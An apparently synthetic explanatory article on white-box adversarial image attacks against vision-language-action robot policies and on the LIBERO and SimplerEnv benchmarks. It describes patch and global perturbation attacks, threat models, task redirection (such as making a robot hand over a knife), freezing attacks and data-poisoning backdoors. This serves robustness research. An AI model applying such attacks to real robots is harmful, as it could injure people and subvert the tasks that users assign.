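# White-box adversarial perturbations on the camera images of robot control policies, and the LIBERO and SimplerEnv benchmarks

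## Robot policies that act from camera images, and what a white-box attacker can do

A robot policy maps what a robot observes to its next actions. For many robot arms, the policy is now a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and outputs small movements of the arm. If the network builds on a pretrained vision-language model, which already relates pictures to text, researchers call it a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Like other networks that process images, VLAs are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are changes to the input, chosen by optimisation, that can alter the output even when a person would barely notice them. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can use them to compute such a change directly. The arm may then miss its object, stop moving, or carry out a different task from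 the one the user asked for.

Researchers first found this weakness in image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used an optimiser to find nearly invisible changes that made a classifier label a range of unrelated photographs "ostrich". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the effect to the networks' largely linear behaviour and derived a fast attack that needs only one gradient computation. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, then attacked policies by perturbing the screens of four Atari games. In many cases, a change of 0.001 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the player network's score by half or more. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) independently reported similar fragility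 at the same time. In November 2024, *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues) extended the attacks to robot arms controlled by VLAs. A small colourful patch in the camera's view raised the average failure rate on simulated tasks from 23.5% to as much as 100%. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, regard that work as the first systematic study of VLAs under patch attacks.

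### One control step, from image to movement

OpenVLA, the policy in those 2024 experiments, is a good example because its parts are simple and public. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a model with about seven billion parameters, trained on 970,000 recorded robot episodes. At each control step, the policy takes one colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and the user's instruction. A visual encoder divides the image into patches and runs them through two pretrained networks, SigLIP and DINOv2. SigLIP's features mostly capture what things are, while DINOv2's keep more of the spatial detail. The encoder joins the two results for each patch into one vector. A projector, a small two-layer network, then maps these vectors into the input space of a language model. The encoder and projector together form the vision stage, the only part of the policy that handles pixels.

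The language-model backbone, Llama 2, receives the image vectors and the words of the instruction as one sequence and continues it with seven tokens, one for each component of the action. Three components are translations along the x, y and z axes, three are rotations about the same axes, and the last opens or closes the gripper. The translations and rotations are relative, so they specify a small movement from the current position rather than a destination. The arm makes the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the next step begins. OpenVLA runs at about six steps a second on one high-end consumer graphics card.

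This arrangement is called a closed loop because each action changes the scene and therefore the next image. OpenVLA depends on the loop more than most policies because it receives only the current image, as *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) points out, so only the state of the scene carries over from one step to the next. After a wrong movement, the next image shows the arm in its new position. If that image is clean, the policy has a chance to correct the mistake, so an attacker has good reason to keep the perturbation in every frame.

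Every operation between the pixels and the probabilities of the seven tokens is differentiable. An attacker with the weights can therefore calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the probabilities for each token, and then change the pixels accordingly.

### Three kinds of action output

Policies with similar vision stages and backbones can produce actions in quite different ways, and an attack has to fit the method the policy uses.

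OpenVLA represents actions as discrete tokens. For each component of an action, the developers divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins, and assigned each bin a token by overwriting the 256 least-used tokens in Llama's vocabulary. The model then generates an action one token at a time, as it would generate text. Neighbouring bins are about 0.007 apart, according to Wang and colleagues, so an attack that only pushes a token into the next bin hardly changes the movement.

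Direct regression outputs actions as numbers instead of tokens. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) replaced OpenVLA's output layer with a small network that maps the backbone's final internal states to action values, and trained it to minimise the average absolute error against demonstrated actions. The resulting policy, OpenVLA-OFT, predicts a sequence of future actions, called an action chunk, in a single pass. In their simulated tests, each chunk had eight actions, and the robot executed all eight before the policy received another image.

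*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) generates actions by flow matching. The policy samples random noise in the shape of a 50-action chunk and turns it into a usable sequence of movements in ten small steps, following directions the network has learned. A separate set of weights, the "action expert", computes these steps using two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles. Because the starting noise differs from query to query, the same image can lead to somewhat different actions, so a reliable attack has to work whatever the starting noise is.

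### What the attacker knows, changes and wants

A threat model is the set of assumptions a study makes about its attacker. For perturbations of camera images, it specifies what the attacker knows, how they may change the images, when they compute the perturbation, and what they are trying to achieve.

An attacker with full white-box access has the architecture and all the weights, and can compute gradients from the action back to the pixels. Xu and colleagues object that this is a stringent requirement. Their own attack needs only the encoders' weights, and it distorts the vectors that the backbone receives without ever computing an action. Other attackers have no weights and see only outputs. In the black-box variant of *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), the attacker submits a patched image, gets back the action the policy would execute, and measures how far it is from the desired action. *VLA-Hijack*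 (2026) is an intermediate case, in which the attacker has full access to one substitute model, computes the patch on that model, and then tries the patch on policies the attacker knows nothing about.

White-box attackers can differ in what they know and can do beyond having the model's weights. In *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the attacker has the complete model but cannot read or change the user's instruction, so the image has to work with any instruction. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can observe only a short initial part of the robot's trajectory. The attacker has far more access in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), and can run complete trial attempts with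 the unfinished perturbation and give the policy a different instruction to see what it would do. All three attackers use the model's internals, but their success rates are not comparable because they work under different assumptions.

Some studies let the attacker alter every pixel but limit the size of each change. Ye and colleagues allow 8/255, meaning that no colour value moves by more than 8 of the 255 steps between its minimum and maximum. To apply such a global perturbation, the attacker needs access to the images somewhere between the camera and the policy. This is plausible, since *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on object detectors that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it. A patch requires less access. It is a small region whose pixels the attacker sets freely, covering about 3.5% of the image in one of the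 simulated tests by Ye and colleagues. People can see a patch, but anyone who can reach the robot's table can print one and put it there. *TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggests disguising it as a tablecloth.

An attacker can compute a new perturbation for every frame, as Huang and colleagues did with Atari games in 2017. On a physical arm running OpenVLA, each computation would have to finish in roughly a sixth of a second, though a simulation can be paused while it runs. Most attacks on VLAs avoid this time limit by computing the perturbation beforehand. For one pair of tasks on a flow-matching policy, Ye and colleagues took about 89 minutes on a data-centre graphics card to compute a global perturbation, which they then added unchanged to each image. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) aims for a single patch that works across all time steps, viewpoints and scenes. FreezeVLA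 optimises the perturbation for one particular image, and Wang and colleagues argue that this is enough because a frozen robot does not change its camera's viewpoint.

Of an attacker's possible goals, the least demanding is to make the robot fail its task, since almost any wrong movement that keeps it from finishing will do. Freezing the robot is more specific, because it must not move at all. Wang and colleagues note that people may mistake a frozen robot for one that is on standby or has finished. An attacker may also want to force a chosen action, such as no movement along one axis at any step, or to make the robot complete a different task. Huang and colleagues' *TRAP* paper gives the example of a robot that hands someone a knife instead of an apple. The arm has to find the knife, grasp it and deliver it, which takes a long sequence of competent movements, while the policy still receives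 the user's original instruction. Ye and colleagues distinguish this from forcing chosen actions because a prescribed trajectory determines how the robot deviates but not which task it completes instead.

Studies mix these options freely, as five of them show:

| Study | Access | Permitted change | Time of computation | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | all weights | patch | beforehand | failure, or a chosen action |
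| Wang and colleagues, FreezeVLA | all weights, instruction unknown | every pixel | for each image | freezing |
| Xu and colleagues | encoder weights | patch | beforehand | failure |
| Huang and colleagues, TRAP | all weights | patch | beforehand | chosen task |
| Ye and colleagues | all weights, trial attempts | every pixel, or patch | beforehand | chosen task |

### Poisoned training data and altered instructions

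None of these attackers changes the policy's weights, and they act only once the robot is running. Data poisoning happens earlier, when someone slips manipulated examples into the training set, often to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in the presence of a trigger. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a backdoored model may behave normally when the trigger is absent, so ordinary testing can miss it. A trigger can be an object on the table, so a backdoor may look like an adversarial patch from outside, but the patch works on a policy that nobody has tampered with. Vetting the training data would therefore help against backdoors planted this way but not against patches.

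Attacks on the instruction change the text rather than the images. *SABER* (2026) studies one that does not require access to the model's weights and aims, among other things, to make the robot take more actions than necessary. Text cannot be changed in tiny continuous steps as pixels can, so the attacker has to make valid edits, such as substituting a word or phrase. These edits appear in any log of the commands, whereas perturbing a camera image leaves the user's logged instruction unchanged.

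### Why researchers give the attacker the weights

Full access is often a realistic assumption because much of robot learning runs on models that anyone can download. OpenVLA's developers published its weights and training code and showed that users can adapt the model on consumer graphics cards. By 2025, many later projects had adopted it as their backbone, according to *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). Newer policies build on a fairly small set of vision-language models, including the Qwen-VL series and PaliGemma, according to *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026). *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) justifies assuming white-box access to the visual encoder by noting that many competitive vision-language models are openly available.

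Open weights give an attacker exact white-box access only to robots that run those weights unchanged. If a company fine-tunes an open model on its own data, the attacker has only an approximation of the resulting weights. For example, OpenVLA's developers found that they had to retrain its visual encoder to get good performance, so the public SigLIP and DINOv2 weights are similar but not identical to the ones in OpenVLA.

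The second reason concerns testing, and it holds whether or not real attackers have the weights. An attacker with full knowledge can do anything a less informed one can, and in Huang and colleagues' Atari experiments, attacks grew weaker the less the attacker knew about the target. *GhostPrompt* (2026) calls the white-box setting standard practice for evaluating the robustness of vision-language models. A developer who wants to know how badly a policy can fail within a given limit on the perturbation should start there, though the result does not predict how often robots in use will be attacked. A failed attack does not prove a policy safe, and testing with only a weak attack can make a policy look considerably more robust than it is. On the same five policies, and with the same limit per pixel, Ye and colleagues redirected the robot in 85.2% of attempts on the scenes they had used to build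 the attack, compared with 46.9% for an earlier method.

The availability of open weights has also determined which benchmarks most of these experiments use. In 2024, Wang and colleagues attacked public OpenVLA variants, each fine-tuned on a different part of LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm.

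## What the LIBERO benchmark measures

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) designed LIBERO to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another and should build on earlier tasks without forgetting them. *LIBERO* gives the example of a robot that can fetch juice from a fridge, learns some other tasks, and then fails at the first one. It may have forgotten where the juice is (declarative knowledge) or how to open the fridge (procedural knowledge), and the benchmark was designed to let researchers study the two separately. Most researchers now use it more simply, to measure how often a policy completes tasks that it has already seen demonstrated.

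### How a task is built and checked

Each task has an instruction, a set of possible starting scenes and a goal. To write the instructions, Liu and colleagues took descriptions of everyday activities from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos, and reduced them to templates such as "Open ...". They filled the templates with objects from Robosuite, a simulator for robot arms. For each instruction, they chose a suitable scene, such as a kitchen, and wrote a file that lists the objects, the region where each may start, and the goal. The procedure can in principle produce an unlimited number of tasks.

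One of the files belongs to the instruction "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it". It places a cabinet, a black bowl and a plate on a kitchen table. The bowl and the plate can each start anywhere in their own 5 cm wide square, and the cabinet can start anywhere in a 2 cm wide square. Each object always starts in the same orientation. In slightly simplified notation, the goal is And(Open(top drawer), In(bowl, top drawer)). Open and In are predicates, statements about the scene that the simulator can evaluate as true or false. The rollout ends in success as soon as both are true.

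Success is therefore a yes-or-no result. An arm that opens the drawer and drops the bowl beside it scores the same as an arm that never moves. The check also ignores anything the goal leaves out, so the arm could knock the plate off the table and still succeed. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) scores safety separately for this reason. In its results, GR00T-N1.7, a newer VLA from NVIDIA, completed more of its rollouts than OpenVLA (94.2% versus 69.4%) but had a lower safety score (72.0% versus 77.4%).

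### The task suites and the original measures

Liu and colleagues generated 130 tasks and grouped them into four suites. Three of the suites have ten tasks each and change one thing at a time:

- In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, and the set of objects stays the same. There are two identical bowls, so the robot has to choose the right one by its location, for example next to the cookie box.
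- In LIBERO-Object, the robot always picks something up and puts it down, but each task has a different object to move.
- In LIBERO-Goal, the objects and their layout are the same in all ten tasks, and only the goal differs. The starting image therefore cannot tell the policy which task to do.

The fourth suite, LIBERO-100, mixes these kinds of variation. It has 90 short tasks, called LIBERO-90, which Liu and colleagues used for pretraining, and ten longer ones, called LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10. A long task may involve putting two objects in a basket. People steered the simulated arm by hand to record 50 demonstrations of each of LIBERO's 130 tasks.

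In the original experiments, a policy learned the ten tasks of a suite in sequence and lost full access to the earlier demonstrations as it went. Liu and colleagues trained it on each task for 50 passes through the data and measured its success rate every five passes, using 20 rollouts each time. From these success rates they calculated three measures:

- Forward transfer is the average success rate on a new task over the 11 measurements made while the policy is learning it. A high value means that the policy learns the task quickly and well.
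- Negative backward transfer is the average loss on a task after the policy has gone on to learn others, so lower is better. Suppose a policy reaches 80% on the first of three tasks, then scores 50% on it after learning the second and 20% after learning the third. The losses are 30 and 60 points, and their average is 45.
- Area under the curve combines the two by averaging a task's forward transfer with its success rates after each later task. If forward transfer in the same example was 60%, the result is the average of 60, 50 and 20, or about 43%.

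Liu and colleagues found severe forgetting when they simply fine-tuned one of their policies on each Spatial task in turn. Forward transfer was 0.72, but negative backward transfer, which measures forgetting, was 0.81, and the area under the curve was only 0.20. The same network scored 0.83 when they trained it on all ten tasks together.

### How researchers use LIBERO now

It is now normal to train on all tasks together, and a plain success rate has largely replaced the three lifelong-learning measures. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a typical procedure in *DIVA*. They fine-tune one policy on demonstrations of 40 tasks from Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, then run it 50 times on each task in the same simulator, for 500 rollouts per suite and 2,000 in all. The rollouts begin from starting states supplied with the benchmark, and *NF-VLA* (2026) specifies that each of the 50 states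 for a task is used exactly once. Some developers, including OpenVLA's, fine-tune a separate policy for each suite instead.

Clean scores, meaning scores without any attack or other disturbance, have risen quickly. *Beyond Which* (2026) lists these success rates, in per cent:

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 84.7 | 88.4 | 79.2 | 53.7 | 76.5 |
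| π0 | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 | 94.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| π0.5 | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| X-VLA | 98.2 | 98.6 | 97.8 | 97.6 | 98.1 |

π0.5 is the successor to π0, and X-VLA is a more recent policy. Much of the improvement came from the long tasks, where OpenVLA failed almost half the time. In November 2026, the policy in *NF-VLA* completed 1,967 of 2,000 rollouts, or 98.35%, and *ΔWAM* (2026) cites 98.6% as the best reported result.

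When scores are this high, the ranking means little. If a policy's true success rate is 98%, chance can move a score based on 2,000 rollouts by about 0.6 points in either direction. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) ran six released policies three times each and got averages between 96.5% and 98.1%. Several of the gaps between neighbouring policies were smaller than the variation between runs of a single policy. Differences between laboratories can be larger. For example, *SafeVLA-Bench* reports 69.4% for OpenVLA, seven points below the usual figure. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a newer robustness benchmark, therefore compares each policy with its own clean score in the same test setup.

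Interpreting a LIBERO score also requires knowing whether the policy was trained on demonstrations of the tasks. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra by giving it the camera images and letting it choose each position of the gripper. At its highest reasoning setting, the model succeeded in 80.6% of rollouts without fine-tuning on the demonstrations. π0.5 does much better on the same tasks, but it was trained on demonstrations of all of them.

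### LIBERO-Plus: changing the scene

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests how much of this success remains when seven factors are varied: the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the layout of the objects, and sensor noise. Each factor has between one and five components. The camera's components are its distance (which can grow to twice the original), its position around the scene, and the direction it points. The layout is changed either by adding objects from a set of 416 distractors or by moving the object that the robot has to handle.

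They generated 14,000 variants of the 40 tasks and ran several widely used policies on them. They then removed the variants that all or most of the policies had solved, which left 10,030. A score on LIBERO-Plus is therefore a score on a deliberately difficult selection, and it overstates how often an ordinary change of scene would cause a failure. It is still a good way to compare policies and factors. The success rates below, in per cent, leave out the separate column for sensor noise, although the totals include it:

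| Policy | Camera | Arm's start | Instruction | Light | Background | Layout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.8 | 3.5 | 23.0 | 8.1 | 34.8 | 28.5 | 15.6 |
| π0 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 58.8 | 85.0 | 81.4 | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4 | 31.9 | 79.5 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 74.2 | 69.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 10.4 | 38.7 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 69.9 | 55.8 |

Changes in geometry reduce success the most. When the camera moves, the same place on the table appears at a different point in the image, and a policy trained with one fixed camera has had no training on such shifts. A second camera on the robot's wrist helps because it moves with the gripper and LIBERO-Plus doesn't change its position on the wrist. When Fei and colleagues replaced the outside camera's image with a black frame, three policies that had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of rollouts. Blacking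 out both views brought success close to zero. An attacker who can perturb only the outside view of such a policy therefore has to do more than make that view useless.

More varied training removes part of the weakness. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional trajectories that varied the cameras, lighting, backgrounds and other conditions, using settings different from those in the test. Overall success rose from 67.9% for a version trained on all four suites to 79.5%, and success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The new data did not vary the arm's starting pose, and success under changes to that pose rose from 21.7% to only 30.3%.

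Policies from 2026 do better, but the gap between clean and changed scenes remains. In the *IndustrialVLA-Bench* runs, six policies within 1.6 points of one another on LIBERO ranged from 70.7% to 85.3% on LIBERO-Plus, averaged over the six factors other than language. π0.5 had the lowest score of the six on LIBERO but the highest on LIBERO-Plus, where the policy with the best LIBERO score came fifth. Three of the six runs did not fully meet the paper's standard for reproducing the official procedure, but the spread on LIBERO-Plus was just as wide among the three that did. *ΔWAM* reports 87.8% on all of LIBERO-Plus for a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change.

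### LIBERO-PRO: testing for memorisation

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that each LIBERO test task has the same instruction, objects, surroundings and success condition as its training task. Only the starting positions differ, and a person can hardly see the difference. A policy could therefore score well by learning one motion for each task and repeating it with small corrections.

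Several experiments by Zhou and colleagues suggest that policies do something like this. They told a policy to put the salad dressing in the basket but replaced the dressing with a can of soup, and the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the arm closed its gripper on empty air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm still moved the dressing to the basket. When they shifted objects more than 0.2 simulator units from their familiar positions, OpenVLA and π0 always failed, while π0.5 sometimes succeeded at shifts of up to about 0.4.

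The benchmark tests such changes systematically by altering the look of the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself, or the surroundings. Zhou and colleagues emphasise that success rates above 90% can fall to zero, but the size of the drop depends heavily on what changes. π0.5, for example, does well as long as the motion it learned is still the right one. In published results that Tang and colleagues averaged over the four suites, it succeeded in 96.0% of rollouts with restyled objects and 95.8% with reworded instructions, but in 20.8% with swapped object positions and 0.75% with a different task in a familiar scene.

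The high score for reworded instructions does not show that the policy understands them. Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that a label such as "Task 5" worked about as well as a full instruction for their policies on LIBERO-Long. Fei and colleagues found that a blank instruction hardly changed OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on the Object suite but lowered it considerably on Long. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero, and the arm usually fetched the original object. The score also depends on how the instructions are reworded. In the *IndustrialVLA-Bench* runs, π0.5 scored only 71.3% on LIBERO-Para, a separate set of paraphrased instructions.

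The policies fail almost completely when both cameras are black, so "memorisation" does not mean that they ignore what they see. They are better described as using the image to recognise a familiar situation and guide a familiar motion, and relying much less on the instruction. If the scene largely determines which task the robot performs, changing what the policy perceives may be enough to redirect it to a different task, even with the same instruction.

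Not every policy trained on LIBERO's narrow scenes behaves this way. Tang and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on LIBERO by trial and error, without demonstrations. It reached only 74.4% on the standard tasks, well below π0.5, but 57.4% when given a different task in a familiar scene. They suggest the difference may arise because their model reasons about the task, whereas π0.5 imitates demonstrations. Practice on varied scenes can also help, as Fei and colleagues' additional training data did. In *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play*, Yoo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested control programs written by a language model. Programs refined only on the original scenes succeeded in 52.0% of test cases from LIBERO-PRO. Success rose to 72.6% after a second model repeatedly proposed scene changes that made the programs fail and the first model repaired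 them.

### What the nearly fixed scenes mean for attack studies

Near-perfect clean scores make the effect of an attack easier to isolate. OpenVLA fails in 23.5% of rollouts without any attack, so if a study counts every failure as a success for the attacker, even an attack with no effect would have a 23.5% success rate. With π0.5, the rate would be about 3%. The Goal suite is also convenient for studying task redirection, because its ten tasks share one scene. An experimenter can check whether the robot has completed the attacker's task by having the simulator evaluate that task's predicates instead of those for the user's task.

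The lack of variety is a drawback, particularly for studies of universal perturbations, which add the same change to every image. Across rollouts of a LIBERO task, the outside camera, background and lighting stay the same, and the objects start within a few centimetres of their usual places. The arm and the object it carries still move, but much of the image barely changes. A single perturbation that works on all these images may therefore be easier to find than one that works in a real kitchen, where people move things and the light changes during the day. This is an inference from the benchmark's design. LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO do not test it, because they change the scenes without adding an attacker.

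To test whether a perturbation works on new scenes, an experiment could compute it on the standard scenes and then apply it to LIBERO-Plus variants with a different camera position or background. Reserving some of the 50 starting states for the test would not be enough, because those states look almost the same as the rest. The experiment would also need unattacked rollouts on the same variants, to separate the effect of the perturbation from that of the new scene. OpenVLA would be a poor choice because it almost always fails once the camera has moved. π0.5 still succeeds in about 71% of the camera variants and 96% of the background variants, which leaves enough successful rollouts for an attack to disrupt.

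## What the SimplerEnv benchmark measures

SimplerEnv, also called SIMPLER, is a set of simulated scenes for testing policies trained on recordings of real robots. Li, Hsu and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) to find out whether the simulator would rank policies in the same order as real trials. LIBERO policies, by contrast, learn from demonstrations recorded in the same simulator that later tests them, so a high score is weak evidence of how well they would control a real arm.

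Simulation is useful because real trials are slow. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that comparing OpenVLA with competing policies took more than 2,500 rollouts and 100 hours of human labour. A single SimplerEnv scene runs about seven times faster than the real robot, and nobody has to put the objects back. Li and colleagues wanted policies that do better in reality to do better in simulation too, but they did not expect the simulated and real success rates to be equal.

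### Two robots and their tasks

SimplerEnv copies two setups for which large sets of real recordings are public. One is the Google Robot, which has a camera on its head. It has four groups of tasks, listed here with the number of real trials per policy:

- pick up an empty Coke can, which may be standing or lying in either of two directions (75 trials)
- move one object near another while a third serves as a distractor (60 trials)
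- open or close the top, middle or bottom drawer of a cabinet (54 trials)
- open the top drawer and put an apple in it (27 trials)

The other robot is the WidowX, a small arm filmed by a fixed camera beside it. Its four tasks are to put a spoon on a towel, put a carrot on a plate, stack a green block on a yellow one, and move an eggplant into a basket. Each task has 24 trials.

Developers usually train policies on real recordings of these robots, as *StarVLA* (2026) does with the Bridge dataset for the WidowX and the Fractal dataset for the Google Robot. The policy has then been trained on this kind of task but not on simulated images. *GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) instead fine-tuned OpenVLA on data sampled from SimplerEnv itself. *E-TTS* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) used data from both SimplerEnv and LIBERO to train a model that chooses between a policy's candidate actions.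 Scores obtained in these ways don't measure how well a policy trained only on real data performs in the simulator.

### Making the simulated arm move like the real one

The same command can move a simulated arm differently from a real one. In both, a controller pulls each joint towards its target. The controller's stiffness setting determines how hard it pulls, and its damping setting determines how strongly it resists fast motion. When Li and colleagues copied these values from the real Google Robot, the simulated arm drifted off course and missed the can it was reaching for.

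The SimplerEnv developers fitted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping values to recordings of the real robot. They took a few real trajectories, replayed the recorded actions in the simulator without camera feedback, and compared the simulated gripper's path with the real one. The error they minimised has two parts, both averaged over the time steps: the distance between the two gripper positions, and a rotation error equal to half the angle between the two orientations. They used simulated annealing to search for the best values in three rounds, each over a narrower range. With those values, the simulated arm picked up the can when it replayed the recorded actions.

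Other physical properties needed less care. Li and colleagues took the density of most objects from GPT-4 or a web search. They later varied the can's mass from 10 to 80 grams and the gripper's friction eightfold, and the agreement between simulated and real rankings barely changed.

### Making the images look real

Modelling a whole kitchen in detail would take a great deal of work. Li and colleagues borrowed the background from a photograph instead, much as film-makers do with a green screen. They took the first frame of a real test video and erased the robot and the movable objects with an image-editing tool. At each step, the simulator renders the arm and objects and supplies a mask M, which is 1 at every pixel they cover and 0 elsewhere. The policy receives the combined image

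I' = M × I_sim + (1 − M) × I_real,

where the multiplication is pixel by pixel, I_sim is the rendered image and I_real is the edited photograph.

They also matched the textures of the parts that remain synthetic. For some objects, they cut the object out of a real photo, aligned the 3D model with it, and projected the photo's colours onto the model. For the arm, they copied colours from real videos. The Google Robot's arm changes colour as it moves through the light, so they made four versions of the arm and averaged the results. They call the whole procedure Visual Matching.

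Matching only part of the simulated scene to the real one can be worse than matching less of it. In a test with three policies on the drawer tasks, simulated and real success differed by 27 percentage points without any matching and by 20 with only the real background. Matching the drawers but not the arm increased the difference to 25 points, and matching everything reduced it to 14. Li and colleagues suspect that policies struggle when parts of a scene do not look as if they belong together.

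The alternative method, Variant Aggregation, averages a policy's score over many simulated versions of a scene, with different backgrounds, lighting, table textures and numbers of distractors. These versions are not meant to resemble the real room. The hope is that their individual errors cancel out.

### Measuring agreement with real trials

Li and colleagues used two measures of agreement. One is the Pearson correlation, r, which measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when each policy's simulated success is plotted against its real success. It is 1 for a perfect rising line and 0 when there is no linear relation. Even if a simulator ranks every policy correctly, r can be below 1 because the relation is curved, and a little noise can change r a great deal if all the policies are about equally good.

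The SimplerEnv paper introduced the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. For every pair of policies, the violation is 0 if the simulator ranks the two in the right order. Otherwise, it is the difference between their real success rates, so misordering two nearly equal policies produces only a small violation. MMRV is the average of each policy's largest violation, and lower values are better.

Suppose that policies A, B and C succeed in 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 of real trials, and in 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5 of simulated ones. The simulator correctly ranks A first but wrongly ranks C above B. The real success rates of B and C differ by 0.1, so the largest violations are 0 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.1 for C. MMRV is the mean of these, 0.2/3, or about 0.067. The Pearson correlation is 0.88. If the simulator had swapped A and B, whose real success rates differ by 0.3, and ranked C correctly, MMRV would be 0.2.

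### The original validation

On the Google Robot, Li and colleagues compared six policies. Three were versions of RT-1, a policy trained on that robot's data, saved at the beginning of training, 15% of the way through, and at the end. The others were RT-1-X and Octo-Base, both trained on pooled data from many robots, and RT-2-X, a VLA. The comparison also included a method that needs no simulator, which is to measure how far a policy's predicted actions are from the recorded ones on stored demonstrations. The averages over the tasks were:

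| Method | MMRV | Pearson r |
|---|---|---|
| Visual Matching | 0.056 | 0.924 |
| Variant Aggregation | 0.143 | 0.778 |
| Error on recorded actions | 0.375 | 0.308 |

Visual Matching did clearly best, and Li and colleagues recommend it. The poor result for action error also matters for attack studies. Small errors can add up or cancel out in a closed loop, so the average error on stored images is a poor guide to whether the robot completes its task.

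MMRV can be near zero even when the simulation ranks some policies in the wrong order. On the Coke can task, the fully trained RT-1 came first in simulation but third in reality. MMRV was only 0.031 because the best three policies were within seven percentage points of one another in the real trials. Success rates also differ between simulation and reality. RT-2-X succeeded in 48.1% of real drawer trials but 25.0% of simulated ones, and Octo-Base moved one object near another in 35.0% of real trials but only 4.2% of simulated ones.

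The choice of policies also made a high correlation easier to achieve. One of the six was an RT-1 that had barely begun training, and its real drawer trials were stopped after two attempts because the operators feared it would damage the robot. Any reasonable simulator should rank such a policy near the bottom. The WidowX evidence is even more limited, with three policies and 24 real trials per task. The simulator ranked the policies correctly on three of the four tasks, but a random ranking of three policies has a one in six chance of being correct on any given task.

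### Changed scenes and a gift-wrapped arm

Li and colleagues also checked whether a change that harms a policy in reality harms it in simulation. They used two versions of RT-1, one of them trained with randomly altered images (augmentation), and changed one feature of the scene at a time. For the real side of the comparison, they used results from an earlier study of tabletop tasks. The table shows the average size of the change in success, in percentage points, whether success rose or fell:

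| Change | RT-1, simulated | RT-1, real | RT-1 with augmentation, simulated | RT-1 with augmentation, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 4.8 | 2.8 | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| Lighting | 5.7 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Distractors | 8.0 | 11.1 | 5.9 | 8.3 |
| Table texture | 14.4 | 38.9 | 18.9 | 16.7 |
| Camera pose | 47.3 | 45.8 | 39.4 | 37.5 |

The changes rank in much the same order in simulation and in reality, with camera pose and table texture at the top in almost every column. The sizes of the effects in simulation are less reliable. For the RT-1 without augmentation, a new table texture had more than twice as large an effect in reality as in simulation.

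The best test of SimplerEnv was whether it could predict how changing the real arm's appearance would affect each policy. In simulation, Octo-Base never picked up the can when the arm had its original simulated texture, but it succeeded in 29.3% of trials with one of the textures matched to the real arm. RT-1-X succeeded in 50.7% to 65.3% of trials, depending on the texture. When Li and colleagues wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29.3% to 0%, and RT-1-X's fell from 76% to 52%. The simulated results had correctly shown that Octo-Base was the more fragile policy. They had also revealed a weakness that an attacker could use, since changing only the arm's appearance was enough to make Octo-Base fail every time.

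### Scores since 2024

Clean scores in SimplerEnv have risen, but they are much more spread out than on LIBERO. These are average success rates on the four WidowX tasks with Visual Matching or the official protocol, as *NoTVLA* (2025), *ActionPiece* (2026) and Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, give them:

| Policy | Success, % | Source |
|---|---|---|
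| OpenVLA | 4.2 | *NoTVLA* |
| π0 | 27.1 | *NoTVLA* |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41.8 | *ActionPiece* |
| CogACT | 51.3 | both |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 61.9 | *NoTVLA* |
| ActionPiece | 71.9 | *ActionPiece* |
| X-VLA | 93.8 | Ide and colleagues |
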